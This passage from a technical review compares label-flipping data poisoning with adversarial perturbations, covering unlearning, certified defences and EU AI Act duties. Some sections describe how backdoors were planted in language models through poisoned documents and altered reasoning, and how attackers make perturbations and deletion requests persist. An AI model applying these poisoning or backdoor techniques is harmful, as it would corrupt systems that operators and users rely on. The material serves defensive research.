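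| Unlearning method | 2,500 flipped labels | 5,000 flipped labels | Backdoor in 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, Unrolling, SalUn | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| ℓ1-sparsity | False labels remained | Worked | Worked |
| FCS | Worked | Worked | Backdoor still worked 35% of the time |
| PGU | False labels remained | Accuracy fell | Worked |

The study emphasises how inconsistent the methods are. Oddly, ℓ1-sparsity did better against the larger attack. Each method ran with the settings from its original paper, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures. Still, three methods worked in all three tests, and they are also fast. In another of the study's tests, SCRUB took about 3% as long as retraining, and Unrolling about 4%.

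These successes depend on finding all the poisoned examples. SCRUB alternates between raising the model's loss on the examples it should forget and training it on the rest of the data. If that data still contains poisoned examples, the model learns them again. According to Schoepf and colleagues, SCRUB had only limited success against a backdoor even when the operator had found at least 80% of the poisoned images.

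Selective synaptic dampening avoids this problem because it edits the parameters directly and doesn't train on the remaining data. For each parameter, it compares F, an estimate of the parameter's importance for the known poisoned examples, with I, its importance for the training set as a whole. If F is more than c times I, it multiplies the parameter by λI/F, unless that would make the parameter larger. With c = 10 and λ = 1, a parameter that is 20 times as important for the known poison as for the whole training set shrinks to a twentieth of its size. Undiscovered poison makes up so little of the training set that it hardly affects I.

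In Goel and colleagues' tests, this method removed a backdoor when the operator knew only 10% of the poisoned images, although overall accuracy dropped significantly. It failed completely on the label-only attack. A trigger may depend on a few parameters that the network uses for little else, but the network probably needs the parameters involved in confusing cats with dogs to recognise either animal, so shrinking them wouldn't help it tell the two apart.

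Schoepf and colleagues refined the method to damage the model less. On their scale, where retraining scored 41%, the original version scored 83% and theirs scored 94%. The average accuracy loss fell from 5.7 points to 1.4. When only one poisoned image had been identified, the new version still scored 68%. All of these results are for backdoors with a trigger in the image, so they give little reason to expect a similar remedy for flipped labels.

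*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the *MUBox* results suggest. Practical unlearning methods failed against several types of poisoning, and the paper concluded that they "currently provide limited benefit over retraining". *Δ-Influence* describes one of the hardest cases, a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew, which makes faint changes to training images. Existing methods failed to remove it even when given the full list of poisoned images, whereas retraining without those images succeeded. The type of poison may explain much of the disagreement. Flipped labels appear to be among the easier kinds to unlearn, provided the operator has found them all.

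Deleting data can also start an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect, then asks the operator to delete the second group. This could work with labels too. In the toy classifier, false labels on 3 and 7 cancel out, but if the attacker then has the example at 3 deleted, the threshold moves from 5 to about 5.92. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed poisoned data whose removal forces the operator into the full retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

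### Further training in language models

Developers usually train language models in several stages, so later stages might remove the effects of poisoned data from earlier ones. The evidence comes from attacks that poison documents or reasoning rather than flip labels, so it applies only to the wider question of whether clean training removes what a model has learned from bad data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The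 attack failed with 100 documents.

So adding more clean data did little to weaken the attack. If the same holds for repairs, removing 80% of 2,000 poisoned documents would achieve very little, because the remaining 400 would still be more than enough for the attack to work.

Clean training after the poisoning had more effect. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training. They did not test whether a backdoor from this first stage survives the later training that makes a model a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

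In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues tested later training directly. They took 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and altered the reasoning for ten chemistry questions to promote an invented textbook. The questions and final answers stayed correct. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on this data recommended the book in about 79% of its answers about chemistry textbooks and other learning materials.

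In a follow-up test, the researchers trained a poisoned model for three more epochs, or passes through the data, on an equally large set of clean examples. The attack's success rate went from 81% to 80%. They also gave a smaller model two epochs of preference training on 10,000 comparisons of mathematical reasoning. The attack's success rate on that model fell from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics test dropped from 63.8% to 51.2%. Some of the nine-point fall in the attack's success rate could be chance, because it was measured on only 100 questions.

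These models recovered much less readily than the image classifiers that Tolpegin and colleagues attacked. The difference may lie in the clean data. Honest participants gave the classifiers correctly labelled pictures of the attacked class, while these models received ordinary reasoning examples and mathematics comparisons, which have little to do with recommending a chemistry book. To remove a fault by further training, an operator would probably do best to use examples from the area where the model errs, which requires knowing where that is.

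### Perturbations that an attacker can reuse

The one-error-per-input rule makes perturbations look short-lived, but the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one each time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single changes, almost invisible to people, that cause a network to misclassify most natural images. They look for a change v within the perturbation budget such that

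Pr[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ p,

where x is a random image and p is the success rate the attacker wants.

The search starts with v = 0 and goes through a collection of images. If adding v to an image doesn't change the network's answer, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this until v changes the answer on enough images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that 2,000 images are enough to find a v that fools ImageNet classifiers about half the time.

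An attacker must still add v to every input, but each addition takes almost no work, and in some settings one action could alter many inputs. If someone could put a suitable mark on a camera lens, for example, every picture the camera took would carry it. The errors would then continue, as they do with flipped labels, until someone cleaned the lens.

A physical perturbation can also cause repeated errors. A sticker on a road sign stays there until someone removes it, and each passing car takes a new picture of it. If 1,000 automated cars pass each day and the sticker makes 5% of them misread the sign, it causes 50 errors a day. Removing the sticker ends these errors without retraining the model, which works normally everywhere else.

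The success rate may be low because real conditions vary. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, notes that a perturbation easily loses its effect when the object moves or rotates or the lighting changes. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation that works from many viewpoints. This usually requires a more visible change, so the physical attacks that last longest may also be the easiest for a passer-by to spot.

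### What survives a model update

A perturbation can still work after the model it was made for has been replaced. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes perturbations that transfer between network designs, between kinds of learning algorithm, and even between models that do different tasks, such as finding objects and outlining them. For an operator, the most relevant case is transfer from one version of a model to the next.

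The clearest measurement comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, which covers a malware detector in commercial use. An attacker who knew the model's parameters could change ten bytes of a malicious file and succeed 90% of the time. Such files succeeded 35% of the time against a model of the same kind trained from a different random starting point. A routine retraining would therefore cut the success rate of existing altered files to about 35%. An attacker can raise that rate by training several substitute models and choosing changes that fool all of them.

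Continuing to train a model seems to offer less protection than retraining it from scratch. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) saved a network after each epoch and tested perturbations made for one saved version on another. Between neighbouring epochs, the perturbations kept more than 93% of their strength on both measures. The network was trained on perturbed images, so ordinary training might give different results.

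An update can also make a model vulnerable to perturbations it used to resist. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this can happen even when developers made the update to improve robustness. Suppose the old model resists 60 of an attacker's 100 altered images and the new one resists 65. If the new model resists 15 images that fooled the old one, it must also be fooled by 10 that the old one resisted. An attacker who keeps failed attempts can try them again after each update.

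Some developers might update a model partly to stop old perturbations from working. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) explores this by adding hidden data to each version's training set, so that attacks on one version are less likely to work on the next. However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made for adversarially trained models transfer significantly better to other models than those made for ordinary ones. An attacker who wants a perturbation to last could therefore compute it on a publicly available adversarially trained model.

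Retraining a model on data that still contains the false labels will probably reproduce the fault, whatever the random starting point. Retraining may stop a stored adversarial perturbation from working, but the attacker can usually compute another.

### Following both attacks through several updates

None of these experiments measures how long an operator takes to notice a fault, although T depends on that as much as on the repair. A study could follow a working service, such as an image-moderation system, for two years. The researchers would run copies of it on its normal update schedule, but only an untouched version would make real decisions. In one copy, they would flip a known set of labels at the start, without telling the engineers which copy or which labels they had changed. They would also store several thousand perturbed images that fooled the first model.

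After every update, the researchers would count how many more errors the copy trained on false labels made on unaltered images than the untouched copy did. They would also retry the stored perturbations on the updated model and compute new ones for it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) includes a small version of the test with stored perturbations, in which perturbations made for four older image classifiers were tried on models from later years. The new study would add false labels and follow a single service through its updates.

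The claim that flips do more lasting harm would hold for that service if the extra errors continued through many updates while the stored perturbations soon stopped working. It would fail if engineers usually found and removed the fault within an update or two while many of the old perturbations still worked. The old perturbations might also stop working while new ones succeeded after every update. No single evasion attack would then last long, but the service would be as easy to attack at the end of the two years as at the start.

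## What protects against each attack, and what can be proved

Retraining and unlearning repair a model after an attack, while other defences try to keep the attack from working. Among these, label cleaning did well in several tests against flipped labels, but the most robust classifier still fails on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. These results suggest that defenders can stop flipped labels but not perturbed inputs, though they compare cleaning a dataset with hardening a model, which are different kinds of defence. A fairer test uses methods that have a version for each attack, such as training against the worst attack, voting over random noise, and splitting the data among many models.

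Some of these defences are empirical, meaning they have held up against the attacks researchers have tried so far. Others come with a certified guarantee, which is a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. Proofs matter because attackers who knew about a defence have defeated many filters and detectors.

### Training against the worst attack

For inputs, the standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry and colleagues:

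minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack on one training example, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. If the trainer searches for each perturbation with ten gradient steps, every update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. The method gives no guarantee, because the search can miss the worst perturbation.

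Adversarial training against label flips works badly for a support vector machine if the inner maximization selects the k flips that raise the loss most, as *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) explains. These flips fall on examples far from the decision boundary, where they are easy to spot and where the model already tolerates outliers. Flips on the examples that determine the boundary do more damage.

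Their method, FLORAL, aims at those examples. The classifier scores an input x by

λ₁y₁k(x₁, x) + … + λₙyₙk(xₙ, x) + b,

where k measures how similar two inputs are, each label y is +1 or −1, and λᵢ is the weight of training example i. Examples that don't affect the boundary have a weight of zero. Training repeats three steps:

1. Rank the training examples by weight and take the top 2k.
2. Flip the labels of k of these, chosen at random.
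3. Adjust the weights by one gradient step on the flipped data.

Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on 2,000 points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The table gives accuracy at the end of training on correctly labelled test points, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Ordinary neural network | Network trained on perturbed inputs |
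|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

FLORAL was almost as accurate as the ordinary support vector machine when the labels were clean, and about nine points more accurate when 15% or 20% of them were false. The results are somewhat noisy, since FLORAL did better with 15% of labels flipped than with 10%.

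The last column is relevant to the view that both attacks exploit the same weakness. Training on perturbed inputs gained 4.5 points at 15% and 6.6 at 20%, but almost nothing at 10% or 25%. Bal and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training does not protect adequately against flipped labels. They used a toy dataset, so the results can't support much more than that conclusion.

The gain was much smaller on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, the language model RoBERTa was right 77.2% of the time. FLORAL, applied to RoBERTa's internal features, reached 86.4%, but an ordinary support vector machine on the same features reached 85.8%, so nearly all the improvement came from changing the type of classifier. With 10% flipped, FLORAL and the ordinary support vector machine tied at 90.4%.

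FLORAL also has the difficulty that the labels it flips may already be false, whereas a trainer who perturbs images starts from correct examples. Bal and colleagues report that it neutralises 25% to 35% of the false labels in the data. This may be partly because flipping a false label corrects it when there are only two classes. The rest remain, and Bal and colleagues accept that the protection may vary with the attack.

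### Voting over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and add random noise to the input many times, with standard deviation σ for each value. The smoothed classifier answers with the class that the noisy copies receive most often. If that class has a probability of at least pA and every other class at most pB, no change to the input shorter than

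R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a perturbation of length 0.64 could change one value by about 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

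The proof uses the fact that moving the input moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to the winning class, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of length 0.5 lowers the winning class's share from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues prove that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

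In practice the defender has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, and a large radius takes many samples. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same answer. A defender who accepts a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee can conclude only that pA is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises to 1.9, but the network must process all of them to certify that one image.

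Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Images classified correctly with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These guarantees show that defenders can protect large photographs against input perturbations, but only to a modest degree. The usual ImageNet test allows each colour value to change by up to 4/255. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation that uses all of this has a length of about 6.1. Only 12% of images had a guarantee at half that length.

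Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, moved the noise from the input to the training labels. In principle, the defender flips each label with probability q, trains a model on the result, records its answer for the input in question, and repeats this many times. If the winning class in a two-class problem gets a share p of the votes, no r flips by an attacker can change the outcome as long as

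r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the right-hand side is 6.3, so the guarantee covers six flips. With q = 0.1 it is 0.29, so the guarantee covers none. More noise hides more of the attacker's flips, but it also makes the models disagree more, which lowers p. Choosing σ for inputs involves the same trade-off. A tighter version of the bound covers about twice as many flips but takes longer to compute.

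Training thousands of models for each prediction would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a given input is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them bound the vote mathematically, without sampling. The guarantee is therefore certain, whereas Cohen and colleagues' holds only with high probability, and computing it adds little to prediction time. However, only the final linear layer can be trained on the labels. The features must come from a network trained without them, because false labels could corrupt the features too.

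In a test with 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, an attacker who chose new label flips for each test picture could change more than 99% of an undefended model's answers, using at most 23 flips per picture. The smoothed model gave correct answers, guaranteed against the same number of flips, for 81.3% of the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, half the test images had correct answers guaranteed against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

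### Splitting the data among many models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a simpler method to limit the effect of a flipped label. They split the training labels into k separate parts, train one model on each, and predict by a vote among the models. A flipped label lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 600 for "truck", 250 for "deer" and the rest spread over other classes. In the worst case, each flipped label changes one model's vote from "truck" to "deer", which narrows the 350-vote gap by two. After 174 flips, "truck" still leads by 426 to 424. One more could produce a tie, so the guarantee covers 174 flips. It can never cover more flips than half the number of models, even if the vote is unanimous.

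A larger k raises that ceiling but leaves each model with less to learn from. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 1,000 parts gives each model 50 labels, or about five per class. To compensate, Levine and Feizi let every model use features learned from all the images without their labels. This is safe only if the attacker cannot change the images, so they also tested a version in which the models share nothing, for attackers who can insert or delete whole examples.

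| Parts | Flips covered for half the test images | Clean accuracy | Insertions or deletions covered for half the test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 9 | 70.2% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 5 | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | None | 44.5% |

When the defense covers only label flips, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowers accuracy by less than two points. The average single model's accuracy falls from 89.1% to 75.8%, but the vote makes up most of the difference. When the defense must also cover inserted examples, the same change severely reduces accuracy. The strength of the label guarantee therefore depends heavily on trustworthy inputs. It would not cover an attack like the one on TikTok, where the attacker added new files to the training data.

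The method also fails where labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tested it on Cora-ML, a network of linked documents in seven classes. With 281 parts, each model received four labels on average, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 parts, accuracy fell from about 79% to about 40%.

The remedy is to let each model label more documents. It first passes its few labels along the links to neighbouring documents, then adds its most confident predictions as labels. All the added labels depend only on the original labels in that model's part of the data, so one flip still changes at most one vote. This substantially improved the guarantees on several datasets and kept clean accuracy competitive.

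Splitting the training set and taking a vote among models trained on the parts may be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, this defence is optimal up to a constant factor, provided the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

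*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies a similar method to inputs. It splits the features so that each model uses different pixels of every image. An altered pixel then affects only one model's vote, whether the attacker changes it in training or in use. But all the models share the same labels, so splitting the features does not by itself limit the effect of a label flip.

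### Exact answers for neural networks

Smoothing and vote counting give a safe lower limit on the number of label flips a model can withstand, but the true number may be much higher. An exact certificate gives the true number. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues derived the first one for neural networks under label flipping in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024).

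Sabanayagam and colleagues use the known result that, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as training a support vector machine with a particular similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel. The support vector machine's solution satisfies a fixed list of conditions for any set of labels. They write these conditions as linear constraints, using three yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, and a standard solver searches for label flips that change the prediction. If the solver proves that there are none within the budget, the prediction is safe.

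In one test, the training data had 20 labels, ten for each of two classes. The best network classified 79% of test items correctly with a guarantee that no single label flip would change the answer, compared with 23% for a network that ignored the links between documents. With four flips, no prediction was safe from an attacker who targeted it. But an attacker has to use the same flips against the whole test set, and more than 40% of the predictions stayed the same whichever four labels the attacker flipped.

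In the worst case, search time grows exponentially with the number of labels, so the method can handle only a few hundred. For a network of ordinary width, the result holds only approximately. Exact proofs are also hard for perturbed inputs, even though the model is fixed, and the best methods work up to about the scale of CIFAR-10. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) points out that a proof for poisoning must also account for the whole course of training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) does this by writing the attack, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem.

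*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) removes much of the limit on scale. Its exact certificate for infinitely wide networks takes only polynomial time under certain conditions, and it works on CIFAR-10. The paper also combines this certificate with voting. Guarantees based on vote counting alone are often far too pessimistic, because they are calculated as if one flip were always enough to change a model's answer.

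Suppose ten models vote seven to three for "truck" over "deer". Two changed votes would produce a tie, so vote counting guarantees the result against only one flip. If the exact certificate shows that an attacker needs at least 40 flips to change any one model's answer, changing two votes takes at least 80, so the guarantee covers 79. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using the exact certificate protected the median image against up to 26.5% more flips than 1,000 parts with vote counting. This suggests that strong guarantees don't require very small parts, though the main tests used infinitely wide networks, and the certificates available for finite networks are looser.

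### What the guarantees cover

A guarantee against label flipping covers up to a certain number of flipped labels in the whole training set, while a guarantee against input perturbation covers changes up to a certain distance from one input. No formula converts a number of flips into a distance. Both guarantee only that the prediction will not change, so a wrong prediction can be guaranteed too.

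The label guarantee is useful even if the operator suspects that the data are already corrupt. If the attacker flipped no more labels than the guarantee covers, the model gives the same answer it would have given with the original labels. A label-flipping attacker must also use the same set of flips against every later input, whereas someone who perturbs inputs can choose a new perturbation for each. Sabanayagam and colleagues' test with four flips shows how much this can help the defender. Guarantees for single predictions, such as Levine and Feizi's, therefore understate the protection against damage to predictions overall.

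The defenses require extra computation at different times. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 CIFAR-10 models took about 0.33 minutes each to train, or five and a half hours in total on one graphics processor, after a single run to learn the features. The operator repeats this work only when retraining. Smoothing over inputs adds computation to every prediction.

The label defences also do better on accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier can have a clean accuracy of 89% and guarantee half its answers against 392 label flips. The best guaranteed classifier for perturbed inputs in Tramèr's comparison got 39% of images right under changes of up to 4/255. But 392 flips are only 0.8% of the labels, and the label-only backdoors on the same dataset used up to 1,500. A dishonest annotator who labels a tenth of the images could flip 5,000. To guarantee answers against that many flips, vote counting would have to split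 the data into at least 10,000 parts, each with at most five labels for ten classes.

Grouping the labels by source might help. Gosch and colleagues prove that the voting guarantee holds however the data are split, as long as each thing the attacker can corrupt affects a known number of parts. An operator with reliable records of who supplied each label could put all of one annotator's labels in the same part, so that a dishonest annotator would control only one vote. The guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of dishonest annotators, instead of a certain number of flipped labels. This would not stop an attacker who opens hundreds of accounts, as spammers do.

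Defenders can prove something about each attack. If few labels are flipped and the inputs are trustworthy, they can prove more about label flipping than about input perturbations, and with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### One guarantee for both attacks

A backdoor attacker corrupts the training data and later alters the input, so separate guarantees for the two stages are not enough. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines them. It calls a prediction (R, ρ)-robust if it stays the same when the attacker changes the training set by up to R and the input by up to ρ.

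The method adds randomness at both stages. In training, it uses either voting over parts or DP-SGD, which adds noise to each gradient step. In use, it adds noise to the input. It then borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a change in the data can affect a random procedure's output. If the whole procedure satisfies

Pr[answer with original data] ≤ e^ε · Pr[answer with attacked data] + δ,

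an attacker can lower the winning answer's probability only so far. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an answer that originally has a probability of 90% keeps at least (0.90 − 0.01)/e^0.5, or 54%. That is more than half, so it still wins.

A single pair of ε and δ loses information when two different kinds of noise are combined, so the method tracks the smallest valid δ for every ε, which gives stronger guarantees. Its experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10. The method also applies to label flips as long as they count toward R. Levine and Feizi's general version, for example, treats a flip as one deletion and one insertion.

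### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, providers must make high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which covers label flipping, and to inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not specify how many flipped labels or how large a perturbation a system must withstand, and it does not require a mathematical proof of robustness.

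These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The EU Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Mills (*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026), the deadline for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028.
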